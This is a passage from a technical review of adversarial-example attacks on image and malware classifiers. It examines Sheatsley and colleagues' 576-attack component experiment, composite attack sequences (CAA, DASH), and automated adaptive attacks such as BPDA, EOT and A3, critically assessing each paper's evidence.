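The full ranking fits this explanation. All eight l2 attacks that combine DeepFool's map with SGD and omit the change of variables fail, while all 16 that combine the map with Adam, which adapts its step sizes, succeed. With l-infinity steps, which keep only the signs, the map appears in the four best attacks. However, the l2 component as the paper defines it would rescale every step to the same length, so the explanation holds only if the code made an exception for this map. The team's later code library, *Adversarial Machine Learning*,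 does treat the map as setting its own step sizes, and uses a step-size multiplier of 1 when the map is paired with SGD or BWSGD.

The full ranking also shows a large difference between optimisers. The table shows how many of the 48 attacks for each optimiser and norm brought accuracy below 1%.

| Optimiser | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 23 | 48 | 46 |
| SGD | 22 | 30 | 45 |
| MBS | 22 | 10 | 44 |
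| BWSGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 144 attacks with BWSGD fail, probably because BWSGD pulls mislabelled images back towards the original, which may return some of them to the correct side of the boundary. According to the paper's text, BWSGD and DeepFool's map both help produce l-infinity attacks that beat PGD and APGD, but the full ranking supports this only for the map.

MBS is unreliable under l2, where it succeeds in 10 of 48 cases, but those 10 include the eight best l2 attacks. Adam never fails under l2, but its best attack ranks 11th. An evaluator who can run only one attack without checking it might prefer Adam, while one who can run many and keep the best result would also want MBS.

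### How rankings change between settings

Sheatsley and colleagues next ranked all 576 attacks by area in each setting and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means two rankings have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Each ranking includes every attack, so the l2 ranking, for example, also contains attacks that take l0 or l-infinity steps.

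On MNIST, attack rankings did not carry over from one norm to another, and the l0 and l-infinity rankings differed most. Rankings were more stable within a norm, but counting computing time affected each norm's ranking differently. From θ = 0 to θ = 2, the l-infinity ranking stayed much the same and the l2 ranking changed gradually, while the l0 ranking changed substantially as soon as time was counted.

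The effect of the dataset also depended on the norm. Under l0, attacks that did well on one dataset tended to do well on most of the others. Under l2, attack rankings agreed moderately across datasets. Under l-infinity, agreement depended on the type of data. The rankings for MNIST and FMNIST were almost identical, and so were the rankings for the two network-intrusion datasets. CIFAR-10's rankings didn't match those of any other dataset under any norm.

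Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the size of the inputs, since a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image. But the CIFAR-10 network is also much deeper, while the MNIST and FMNIST networks are nearly the same, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the network. Most of the models on RobustBench are large networks for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the detailed MNIST results may not apply to them.

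Adversarial training had an even larger effect in some cases. The team took the ten best attacks on the normal MNIST network under an l2 budget, without counting time, and checked where they ranked on the robust network. Their median rank was 445th out of 576. Ten attacks drawn at random would have a median rank of about 288, so choosing attacks by their success on the normal network was worse than choosing them at random. The team chose to highlight this extreme case, and it involves a change of norm, because the robust network had trained against l-infinity changes. Even so, it is a clear reason not to test a defence with attacks chosen for their success on undefended models.

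Giving more weight to computing time made the l2 rankings for normal and robust models more alike in almost every case. An attack takes about as long on a robust network as on a normal one of the same design, so a ranking that depends heavily on time will look similar for both. The greater similarity is therefore probably weak evidence about the attacks' strength.

### Comparing components with 1,690 tests

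To find out why some attacks do well, Sheatsley and colleagues compared two options for a component at a time. A typical hypothesis is that cross-entropy is better than the Carlini–Wagner loss on the Phishing dataset. To test it, they paired each cross-entropy attack with the one that differs only in using the Carlini–Wagner loss, and compared the two areas.

The components allow 20 such pairs of options. Testing each pair under 70 conditions that fix a dataset or a threat model gives 1,400 tests. Conditions that fix an option of another component, such as "when the optimiser is Adam", add 290 more tests.

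The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within matched pairs lean to one side more than chance would explain. They also reported an effect size, the share of pairs in which the first option had the smaller area. On MNIST, for example, SGD beat BWSGD in 99% of pairs. With so many tests, some would look significant by chance, so the team divided the usual threshold of 0.01 by 1,690, and 1,536 tests were still significant.

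| Component | Tests | Significant | Winners among the significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 504 | 503 | Adam 50%, SGD 33%, MBS 16% |
| Loss | 504 | 472 | Identity 224, cross-entropy 161, Carlini–Wagner 87, DLR 0 |
| Norm of the steps | 255 | 205 | l-infinity 163, l0 34, l2 8 |
| Saliency map | 255 | 187 | No map 131, either map 56 |
| Random restart | 86 | 83 | With 51, without 32 |
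| Change of variables | 86 | 86 | Without 86 |

Adam's 50% share of wins means it won nearly every comparison it was in, because each optimiser takes part in only half of the optimiser tests. The paper describes all 503 tests as comparisons between Adam and another optimiser, which obscures this. SGD's share matches what it would get by beating MBS and BWSGD almost every time, and MBS's share matches wins over BWSGD alone. The resulting order (Adam, SGD, MBS, BWSGD) is the same as in the counts of successful l2 attacks on MNIST.

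Attacks that used the change of variables did worse in every test than attacks without it. On MNIST, every l-infinity attack that used it needed a budget of at least 0.72, while PGD needed 0.29, and no l0 attack that used it succeeded. The team removed it from the *Adversarial Machine Learning* library and added a third way to choose the starting point, so the library can build 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 attacks.

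Random restart helped in most of its tests, but it was a poor choice for l0 attacks. Successful l0 attacks on MNIST needed budgets of 0.10 to 0.17 without it, but at least 0.60 with it because the random start altered nearly every pixel. The later library fixes this by randomising only as many pixels as the l0 budget allows, so the original result reflects one implementation of random restart.

The success of the identity loss surprised the team, since it lowers the true class's logit and ignores the other classes. A likely explanation is that cross-entropy loses its gradient when a network is very confident, as in the gradient masking example in the first section. The identity loss avoids this problem because it does not pass through the softmax function.

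DLR won no significant test, even though the best l0 and l2 attacks on MNIST use it as their loss. There are two reasons not to dismiss it. On two-class data such as Phishing, the team's version of DLR has a gradient of zero, which worsens its results in every test that pools the datasets. The tests also compare each option across all the combinations that include it, so a loss can do poorly in most combinations and still be part of the best one, as MBS is.

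The choice of measure can even reverse the advice about which saliency map to use. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude from the MNIST budgets for l0 attacks that JSMA's saliency map limits its performance and that DeepFool's map, or no map, is almost always better. They conclude from the hypothesis tests that attacks with JSMA's map are likely to beat those with DeepFool's on MNIST under an l0 budget. These conclusions need not contradict each other, because the first concerns attacks that take l0 steps and the second concerns the whole pool, ranked by area.

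### What the significance levels can support

In the 344 strongest tests, the p-values were below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer to represent. They were calculated as if the pairs were independent, which they are not. All the attacks on a dataset target the same network, and many share most of their components. An attack with BWSGD and its SGD counterpart, for example, can take identical steps until the image is mislabelled (see the previous section).

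A test of two optimisers on one dataset has 144 matched pairs of attacks. Pooling all 63 threat models would turn these into 9,072 comparisons, but the 21 values of θ for each norm only weight the same distances and times differently. The ten trials also add little information, because the team found that rankings were highly correlated between them. The tests are good evidence about these networks, but they can't show that a result would hold for another network, because the experiment has only one network design for each dataset.

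Effect sizes are more useful here. For instance, when attacks don't use the change of variables, cross-entropy is significantly better than the Carlini–Wagner loss, but it gives the better attack in only 61% of the pairs. An evaluator who dropped the Carlini–Wagner loss because the difference was significant would lose the better attack in more than a third of cases.

Another limitation is that the team tested only one value each for Carlini–Wagner's constant c and the momentum strength of MBS, so a component may have lost because its settings didn't suit its partners or the network. Mura and colleagues' experiments with tuned attacks, described in the previous section, suggest that settings can matter about as much as components. The later library can search for c and repeat attacks from several random starts. According to its documentation, all 432 attacks often push accuracy below 1% within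 about 100 iterations at a budget of 15%. In the original experiment, even the best l-infinity attack on MNIST needed a budget of at least 0.22 to do so. The documentation doesn't rank the attacks, so it's unclear which of the original findings would still hold after the changes to the code.

### Cross-entropy and robust models

When Sheatsley and colleagues repeated the tests on the adversarially trained models, most results changed little. The effect size moved by ten percentage points or more in 334 of the 1,690 tests, about a fifth. Many of the largest changes were on CIFAR-10 and MalMem.

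| Comparison on CIFAR-10 | Wins on the normal model | Wins on the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over DLR | 51% | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss over DLR | 49% | 81% |
| No saliency map over DeepFool's map | 30% | 74% |

The team suggests that cross-entropy works well here because it was the loss used both to train the network and to generate the PGD attacks in that training. If so, evaluators should include an attack that uses the training loss. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't train a network with a different loss to check whether the best attack loss would change too.

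The result also conflicts with Croce and Hein's comparison of losses on robust models, in which APGD did more than five points better with DLR than with cross-entropy. Defences that mask gradients probably explain part of the gap, since cross-entropy can fail badly against them. The measures also differ, because Croce and Hein tested each model at a fixed ε, whereas the area covers the entire range of budgets. An attack with the smaller area could therefore still be weaker at the one budget a benchmark uses.

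The robust CIFAR-10 network may also be unusual. Its training settings list three "epochs" of PGD with a step size of 0.01, where an epoch appears to mean one attack step. This is a short attack for training, and the paper doesn't report the network's robust accuracy. The paper's ranking of Adam above SGD for robust models on MalMem also needs care, because Adam had the smaller area in only 46% of the pairs.

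### Later evidence

Larger comparisons have since suggested that fewer attacks are strong. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and very few attacks beat all the others. It also found implementation problems that kept many attacks from reaching better solutions or from running at all. A similar problem could explain why all 144 attacks with BWSGD failed, since that optimiser comes from FAB, which works well in Croce and Hein's tests. Scionis and colleagues tested their attack ensembles on models they had not used to build them, a check that the 576-attack experiment lacks.

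Extra attacks also seem to add little against the strongest defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) started with a new attack, the probability margin attack (PMA), and added others to build an ensemble of 17. For the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, the full ensemble changed measured robustness by less than one percentage point. The best single addition, a targeted version of APGD, lowered it by at most 0.52 points. These figures measure robust accuracy at a fixed budget, so they don't contradict the 41% and 50% reductions in budget on MNIST. But those reductions come from a small, undefended digit classifier, and an evaluator shouldn't expect a larger pool to lower a strong defence's score by nearly as much.

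## Chaining whole attacks into sequences

Another approach runs several whole attacks in a row, each starting from the previous one's output, rather than recombining the parts inside attacks as Sheatsley and colleagues did. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2 logits, and an attack narrows the lead to 0.5 before it stalls. A second attack might also stall if it started from the original photograph, but if it starts from the altered image, it only has to close the remaining 0.5.

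Mao, Chen and colleagues automated the search for good sequences in *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020). In their introductory example, rotating and shifting an image before running FGSM gave an error rate 26% higher than an ensemble of the same two attacks. Their method is usually called CAA, but *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses the same abbreviation for a different method.

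### Building a sequence

CAA draws on a pool of 32 operations.

| Setting | Operations |
|---|---|
| l-infinity (6) | FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, Carlini–Wagner, MultiTargeted, SPSA |
| l2 (6) | PGD, PGD with momentum, Carlini–Wagner, MultiTargeted, DDN, Square Attack |
| Unrestricted (19) | 17 image corruptions such as fog and blur, a spatial attack (rotation and shifting), SPSA |
| All settings (1) | Identity, which leaves the image unchanged |

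MultiTargeted repeats PGD with a different wrong class as the target each time. SPSA estimates gradients by changing all the pixels at random and comparing the classifier's outputs. DDN is similar to the l2 Carlini–Wagner attack but faster.

Each operation has a magnitude ε, which limits its change to the image it receives, and a number of steps t. A sequence of three attacks then computes

x₁ = A₁(x; ε₁, t₁), x₂ = A₂(x₁; ε₂, t₂), x₃ = A₃(x₂; ε₃, t₃).

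Mao and colleagues allow eight evenly spaced values for each setting. For l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, the magnitudes run from 1/255 to 8/255, and the gradient-based attacks take up to 200 steps. Step sizes adapt automatically, as in APGD, so the search doesn't have to set them. With six attacks and the identity operation, the number of three-part sequences is

(8 × 8 × 7)³ = 448³ ≈ 90 million.

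Many of these are duplicates. The identity operation has no settings and FGSM always takes one step, so each position has 1 + 8 + 5 × 64 = 329 distinct options, which gives about 36 million sequences. The identity operation lets the search find sequences of one or two attacks.

Because each attack measures its change from the image it receives, the changes can add up to more than the perturbation budget. If one attack brightens a pixel by 6/255 and the next by another 5/255, the total of 11/255 exceeds a budget of 8/255. CAA therefore includes a re-projection step between attacks, which clips or rescales the accumulated change if it exceeds the budget for the whole sequence. Clipping would reduce the 11/255 to 8/255. Under l2, rescaling would multiply a change of length 0.8 by 0.625 to meet a budget of 0.5.

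Re-projection keeps the final image in the same allowed region as the output of a single attack, so chaining can only help by finding adversarial examples there that the individual attacks miss.

### Searching with a genetic algorithm

The search tries to minimise

−(number of images fooled) + α · (total number of steps).

For l-infinity attacks, Mao and colleagues set α to 0.001. Taken literally, the formula gives 1,000 extra steps the same weight as one image. The CIFAR-10 search used 4,000 training images, so success had far more weight than speed.

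They searched with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It started with 20 random sequences and produced ten new ones in each of 40 generations. It made each new sequence by combining parts of two good ones and randomly altering some of the settings. It tried about 20 + 40 × 10 = 420 sequences, or roughly one in every 200,000 possible sequences.

| Search method | Robust accuracy | Search time |
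|---|---|---|
| 100 random sequences | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

NSGA-II did best, but it tried about four times as many sequences as the random search. The random result is also surprisingly poor, since PGD alone brought the same model down to 51.95%. Low magnitudes are a likely cause, because a random sequence of three has a (7/8)³ = 67% chance of containing no operation at full magnitude. In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) started their search with every magnitude at the maximum because they expected sequences without a full-strength attack to do much worse. A random search with every magnitude at the maximum would have been a fairer test of the genetic algorithm.

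The user still has to pick one of the trade-offs between success and computation that NSGA-II returns. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) object in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* that it is hard to know how to weight the two. The user must also set the maximum sequence length. Mao and colleagues found that longer sequences were stronger, though length mattered least under l2, and they used three attacks by default.

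### Small gains on CIFAR-10

The best l-infinity sequence for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, then Carlini–Wagner for 125, all at the full 8/255. Mao and colleagues tested it on seven defences using the 10,000 test images. They also searched for a new sequence for each defence. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

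| Defence | AutoAttack | Ensemble from CAA's pool | Fixed sequence | New sequence for each defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTrain | 49.25 | 49.58 | 49.18 | 49.18 |
| TRADES | 51.28 | 51.51 | 51.19 | 51.10 |
| AdvPT | 54.92 | 55.02 | 54.82 | 54.69 |
| MMA | 41.44 | 41.56 | 40.87 | 40.69 |
| JEM | 8.15 | 8.33 | 7.47 | 7.28 |
| PCL | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semi-Adv | 59.53 | 60.12 | 59.45 | 59.38 |
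| Gradient evaluations per image | 4,850 | 800 | 800 | Not reported |

The fixed sequence beat AutoAttack on every defence, but on four of the seven the gain was at most 0.1 points. On AdvTrain it was 0.07 points, or seven images out of 10,000. The table has no error bars, and random starting points could plausibly account for a difference that small.

The comparison with the ensemble is more useful because the sequence and the ensemble both used 800 gradient evaluations. The sequence did 0.2 to 0.9 points better, but chaining may not explain the whole gain. The ensemble consisted of MultiTargeted, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, so the two methods didn't use the same attacks. Mao and colleagues also kept the intermediate outputs of each sequence and counted the best result for each image, so their reported figures are for a combination of a sequence and an ensemble. A cleaner test would run the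 same three attacks with the same settings, once in a chain and once with each attack starting from the original image.

The gains were larger on ImageNet. The fixed sequence lowered an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy to 38.30%, compared with 40.03% under AutoAttack, and a second defence's to 19.41%, compared with 21.54%. Mao and colleagues suggest that ImageNet leaves more room for improvement because it has more classes and larger images. They say they evaluated on 1,000 images, but 40.03% of 1,000 is not a whole number, so at least some of the figures must be averages or come from a different number of images. It's therefore unclear whether the attacks were tested in exactly the same way.

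### The cost of the search

The paper describes CAA as six times faster than AutoAttack, which matches the ratio of 4,850 to 800 gradient evaluations. The 800 looks wrong at first because the listed steps add up to only 200. But MultiTargeted repeats its run for nine wrong classes, so the total is

9 × 50 + 9 × 25 + 125 = 800.

The best single attack fits the same pattern, with 100 steps of MultiTargeted listed as 900 evaluations. The formula that guided the search adds up the steps without this factor of nine. If the code did the same, it counted only a ninth of MultiTargeted's evaluations.

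Counting gradient evaluations probably understates how much computation AutoAttack needs. Square Attack, one of its four attacks, can make up to 5,000 tries per image. These don't count as gradient evaluations, but they can outnumber the 4,850 gradient evaluations reported for all four attacks.

The more serious omission is the three GPU-days of searching. If the average sequence tried used as many gradient evaluations per image as the final one, the search needed about 420 × 4,000 × 800 = 1.3 billion. A full run of AutoAttack on 10,000 images needs 48.5 million, according to the paper, so the search took as much computation as about 28 such runs. An evaluator would have to reuse the sequence on about 33 models before the computation saved over AutoAttack made up for the search. Searching again for every defence is therefore much slower than AutoAttack, and on these seven defences it lowered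 robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points compared with the fixed sequence.

### Chaining without a common budget

The largest effect came in a contest in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could change a photograph in any way that left the answer clear to human judges. Mao and colleagues attacked the two leading defences, LLR and TRADESv2, using only the contest's warm-up attacks as components. They kept the contest's settings and varied only which operations they used and in what order, which left 20³ = 8,000 possible sequences of three.

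| Attack | LLR | TRADESv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image corruptions | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Spatial | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Boundary Attack | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| SPSA | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CAA sequence | 7.9% | 4.0% |

The best sequence applied fog twice and then ran 100 steps of SPSA. SPSA may change each pixel value by at most 16/255, but here it starts from a foggy image, which can already differ from the original by much more than that, and the result is not projected back toward the original. The sequence can therefore produce images that none of its components could produce alone, which isn't possible when every attack shares one lp budget. This probably explains much of the difference between a 0.07-point gain on CIFAR-10 and a drop of more than 90 points here.

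The result is good evidence that a defence can resist several changes separately but fail when they are combined. It is weaker evidence that the defences failed at their intended task, because two layers of fog are heavier than the single layer they had faced. The paper doesn't report accuracy after the double fog alone, so we can't tell how much SPSA added. It shows sample images as evidence that the birds and bicycles remain recognisable, but doesn't report a test with human judges. Mao and colleagues concluded that no good defence against CAA exists in the unrestricted setting, which is a broad claim to base on two models and one two-class task.

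### Reusing a sequence on other models

The sequence found for ResNet-50 also worked on other networks and datasets. Mao and colleagues tried it on three more CIFAR-10 architectures and on models for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST and CIFAR-100. It beat AutoAttack by 0.19 to 0.45 points on all six models. A new search for each model gained at most another 0.17 points, and for DenseNet it returned the same sequence.

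All six models were adversarially trained, so this experiment shows transfer between networks and datasets but not between kinds of defence. The seven CIFAR-10 defences are more varied, though several also rely on adversarial training. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence might not transfer to another defence and recommend a pool of strong, diverse attacks to make transfer more likely. A defence that masks gradients could still defeat the fixed sequence, since all three of its attacks follow gradients.

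Transferring the adversarial images themselves is harder. In a separate experiment, the team computed attacks on a substitute model and tried the resulting images on a target with a different architecture. All six of the best sequences began with a weak FGSM step, which the white-box search had rejected in favour of stronger attacks. The sequences lowered the target's accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 points more than the best single attack did. They outperformed an ensemble by at most 0.6 points, and in one of the six cases the ensemble was better. The search scored every candidate sequence by the target's accuracy, so a real attacker would need to submit images to the target for each one, even though the final attack needs no gradients from it.

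### How sequences differ from ensembles

A sequence of attacks may fool the classifier on an image where each attack fails on its own. Unlike in an ensemble, however, the order of the attacks affects the result, and adding another attack can make it worse. A later attack can undo an earlier success unless the evaluator keeps the intermediate images.

Ensembles are also much easier to search than sequences. As Liu and colleagues point out, an evaluator can run each attack once, record which images it succeeds on, and use those records to score any ensemble. With CAA's 448 settings, 448 runs would be enough to score every ensemble of three. This doesn't work for sequences, because the second attack's result depends on the image the first one produced.

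Sun and colleagues let the search choose how to connect attacks, so evaluators don't have to choose an ensemble or a sequence in advance. Each attack can start from the original image or from any earlier attack's output. With three attacks, the second has two possible starting points and the third has three, so there are six arrangements. One is a pure ensemble, one is a pure sequence, and the other four are mixtures, such as the second and third attacks both starting from the first one's output.

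### Blending attacks for visual quality

CAA picks one attack for each position. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) instead runs every attack at every stage and averages the resulting images. The method, called DAASH in an earlier version, is designed to fool the classifier while keeping the image visually close to the original, as measured by a similarity score instead of an lp norm.

The pool contains ten attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and FAB, and an option that leaves the image unchanged. Stage j computes

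xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ · Aᵢ(xⱼ₋₁),

where Aᵢ is the i-th attack and wⱼᵢ is its weight. The weights come from a softmax, so they add up to one. If two attacks have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the first brightens a pixel by 0.02 while the second darkens it by 0.02, the pixel becomes brighter by about 0.009. The next stage then runs all the attacks again from the blended image. With three stages and 11 options, DASH has to learn only 33 weights, which it then uses for every image.

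It learns them by minimising

1.3 · p_y + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM(x, x′)),

where p_y is the classifier's probability for the true class and x′ is the final image. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. If the true class still has a probability of 0.10 and the SSIM is 0.94, the loss is 0.13 + 0.06 = 0.19. Training lasts 100 epochs.

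Nafi and colleagues tested DASH on seven robust models from RobustBench, using 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also put the attacked images through four clean-up defences, including JPEG compression and a network trained to remove adversarial changes. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-100 model. AdvAD is a recent attack designed for visual quality. The paper multiplies SSIM by 100.

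| Attack | Success without clean-up | Average success, with and without clean-up | SSIM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 82.56% | 76.77% | 92.09 | 0.33 |
| AdvAD | 82.20% | 79.14% | 83.18 | 0.51 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100.00% | 84.14% | 94.38 | 0.11 |
| DASH | 100.00% | 99.77% | 94.43 | 0.96 |

Carlini–Wagner is a stronger competitor to DASH than AdvAD, over which the paper's abstract highlights a 20.63-point improvement. Without clean-up, Carlini–Wagner is within 0.4 points of DASH on all six CIFAR models. It is also several times faster and has a higher SSIM on four of the seven models. DASH's main advantage is that its images still fool the classifier after clean-up.

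Nafi and colleagues explain why. Their Carlini–Wagner attack stops pushing the image further once the label changes, so a little JPEG compression can move it back across the decision boundary. DASH's loss continues to reward lower confidence in the true class. But Carlini–Wagner also pushes further when its margin setting is raised, and the paper lists this margin as zero. Without results for larger margins, it's hard to know how much of DASH's advantage requires ten attacks and learned weights.

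The number of stages made a large difference on the same CIFAR-100 model.

| Stages | Success without clean-up | Average success | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.85% | 51.88% | 98.48 |
| 2 | 100.00% | 99.49% | 94.59 |
| 3 | 100.00% | 99.77% | 94.43 |
| 5 | 100.00% | 99.98% | 92.92 |

A single stage does much worse than Carlini–Wagner alone, probably because an average of several adversarial examples may not be adversarial. Nafi and colleagues attribute the jump in success at two stages to chaining, which they expect to help the attack escape poor local optima. A larger total change to the image could also explain the jump. Each l-infinity attack may move a pixel value by 7/255 from the image it receives, and the paper describes no re-projection between stages. Three stages could therefore move a value by up to 21/255, and Carlini–Wagner has no fixed limit. The fall in SSIM after the first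 stage is consistent with a larger change. DASH's success rates therefore can't be compared with robust accuracy at a fixed ε, such as the figures on RobustBench.

A larger pool of attacks didn't reliably help. On this model, a blend of three attacks (PGD, PGD with momentum and Carlini–Wagner) averaged 98.16% success, while one blend of nine averaged 95.43%, with a slightly better SSIM. Learning new weights for each model also made little difference. Weights learned on any of the seven models gave an average success rate of at least 96% on all the others, even across datasets, so an evaluator could usually reuse one set of weights.

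## Searching for an attack that fits a particular defence

A defence that masks gradients could defeat even the best sequence that Mao and colleagues found. Experts usually read the code of such a defence, work out what is blocking the standard attacks and design an adaptive attack by hand to overcome it. Newer methods automate part of this work, either by searching a large set of attack components for those that suit the defence or by giving its code to a language model.

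### Why fixed attacks miss

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences that leading machine learning conferences had recently accepted. The designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, but they commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent with a suitable loss, and were simpler than the designers' own.

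One of the 13 defences is k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues. As the first section described, Square Attack did better on it than the gradient-based attacks. The defence keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, values of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises 2.9 to 3.1, the result is instead 5, 0, 3.1 and 0, and the next layer receives a very different input. The gradient doesn't reflect these jumps, so it is a poor guide to where the adversarial examples are.

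Another defence, by Hu and colleagues, uses a detector to reject suspicious images, and an overconfident prediction can lead it to reject an attack. Cross-entropy keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in a wrong label, so an attack that maximises it can produce a mislabelled image that the detector rejects. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if optimising it perfectly could still fail to produce a successful attack.

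The first defence requires an attack that doesn't rely on gradients, and the second requires one with a different loss. No single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They also found that many designers had combined their defence with adversarial training and got less robustness than from adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was too weak to find the adversarial examples the network needed to learn from.

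### Recovering a gradient with BPDA and EOT

Many adaptive attacks reuse two techniques from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The paper examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Its attacks broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partially.

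Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is for defences with a step that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. BPDA sends the image forward through the real rounding step, but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. If g is the blocking step and f is the rest of the network, this means that

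∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

If the loss rises with the rounded value, the attack raises the original pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, it can raise a pixel from 0.43 to 0.461, which rounds to 0.5. The approximate gradients make each update less accurate, so the attack often needs more iterations. The forward pass must still use the defence's real operation. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective on one defence and failed completely on another.

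The stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, or a small network trained to imitate the blocking step. Yao, Bielik and colleagues, whose search tool the next part describes, compared the options on two defences. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under 50 steps of APGD-CE.

| Blocking step | Identity | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
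| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of on/off values) | 18.5 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| JPEG compression | 9.6 | 10.3 | 14.9 |

The two-layer network is the best choice for the first defence and the worst for the second, probably because it overfits when it has little data to learn from. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports a similar failure on a defence that applies many random image transformations, where BPDA with trained stand-ins did worse than using the identity for every transformation. A weak result from BPDA may therefore reflect a poor stand-in rather than a robust defence.

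Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If a defence rotates each image by a random angle, every pass through the network gives a different gradient. EOT averages the gradients over n random draws r₁ to rₙ:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x).

Suppose four draws give slopes of 0.9, −0.5, 0.4 and 0 for one pixel value. The average is 0.2, so the attack should raise the value to increase the loss, but an attacker who saw only the second draw would lower it. Computation grows with the number of draws, so an attack with 100 steps and 40 draws per step needs 4,000 gradients instead of 100.

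### The components of A3

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) studied adaptive attacks built by experts and turned the recurring techniques into components. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A3), searches for a combination of these components that suits a given defence.

| Component | Options |
|---|---|
| Attack | FGSM, PGD, APGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, FAB, Square Attack, NES |
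| Settings | Step sizes, number of steps, random start, repeats, EOT draws and others |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, hinge, L1, DLR, logit matching |
| Goal of the loss | Untargeted, targeted, or the difference between the two |
| Output that the loss uses | Logits or probabilities |
| Network | Original, with layers removed, or with BPDA |

NES needs many queries to estimate gradients from the network's outputs. The hinge loss is the Carlini–Wagner loss without its distance term. The loss that Yao and colleagues call L1 is Sheatsley and colleagues' identity loss, which lowers the score of the true class. Logit matching picks a real image from another class and tries to reproduce its logits, which can help against detectors because the network's output then resembles its output for a normal image. Cross-entropy works only with probabilities, so the loss has 4 × 3 × 2 + 3 = 27 versions.

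A3 combines attacks using a grammar, a set of rules for building valid expressions. The simplest expression is a single attack with its settings and loss. Four of the rules modify an expression by turning on its random elements, averaging its gradients over a number of EOT draws, repeating it, or giving it a time limit in seconds. The result is also a valid expression, so A3 can apply another rule to it. For example, it can average APGD's gradients over 20 draws and then run that whole attack three times. Another rule joins two expressions and uses the second if the first fails. Yao and colleagues call this a sequence, but both attacks start from the original image, so it is an ensemble in the terms used here.

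A3 can also change the network before attacking it. It can delete any layer whose output has the same size as its input, or use BPDA with one of the three stand-ins in the table above. A3 computes the adversarial example on this substitute model and then checks whether it fools the original network, so a deleted layer can't produce a false success. A3 needs the code that classifies images but not the training data or the training method.

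### How the search works

A3 starts by choosing the substitute model. It runs APGD-CE with BPDA wherever BPDA could apply, then tries removing each removable layer, and keeps the version on which the attack does best. This takes only a small share of the search time. However, only APGD-CE influences the choice, so the search could reject a change that would have helped an attack with a different loss.

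A3 then builds an ensemble of three attacks greedily. It looks for the strongest single attack, removes the images on which that attack succeeds, and looks for the attack that does best on the rest. If the first attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images, the second is scored only on the other 40. This favours attacks that complement each other, but the best single attack may not belong to the best group of three.

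The Tree of Parzen Estimators picks 64 candidates in each round. It divides the settings tried so far into good and bad ones, models how each group is distributed, and proposes new settings that are more typical of the good group than the bad. In one search, it tried APGD 18 times and NES only seven times. It beat random choice by a modest 1.3 points on average and by up to 8.0 on one defence, and Yao and colleagues describe random search as competitive.

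Testing all 64 candidate attacks on 10,000 images would take 640,000 runs, one per attack per image. A3 avoids most of these runs by using successive halving. It tests every candidate on a few images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats.

| Stage | Candidates | Images | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Total | | | 11,200 |

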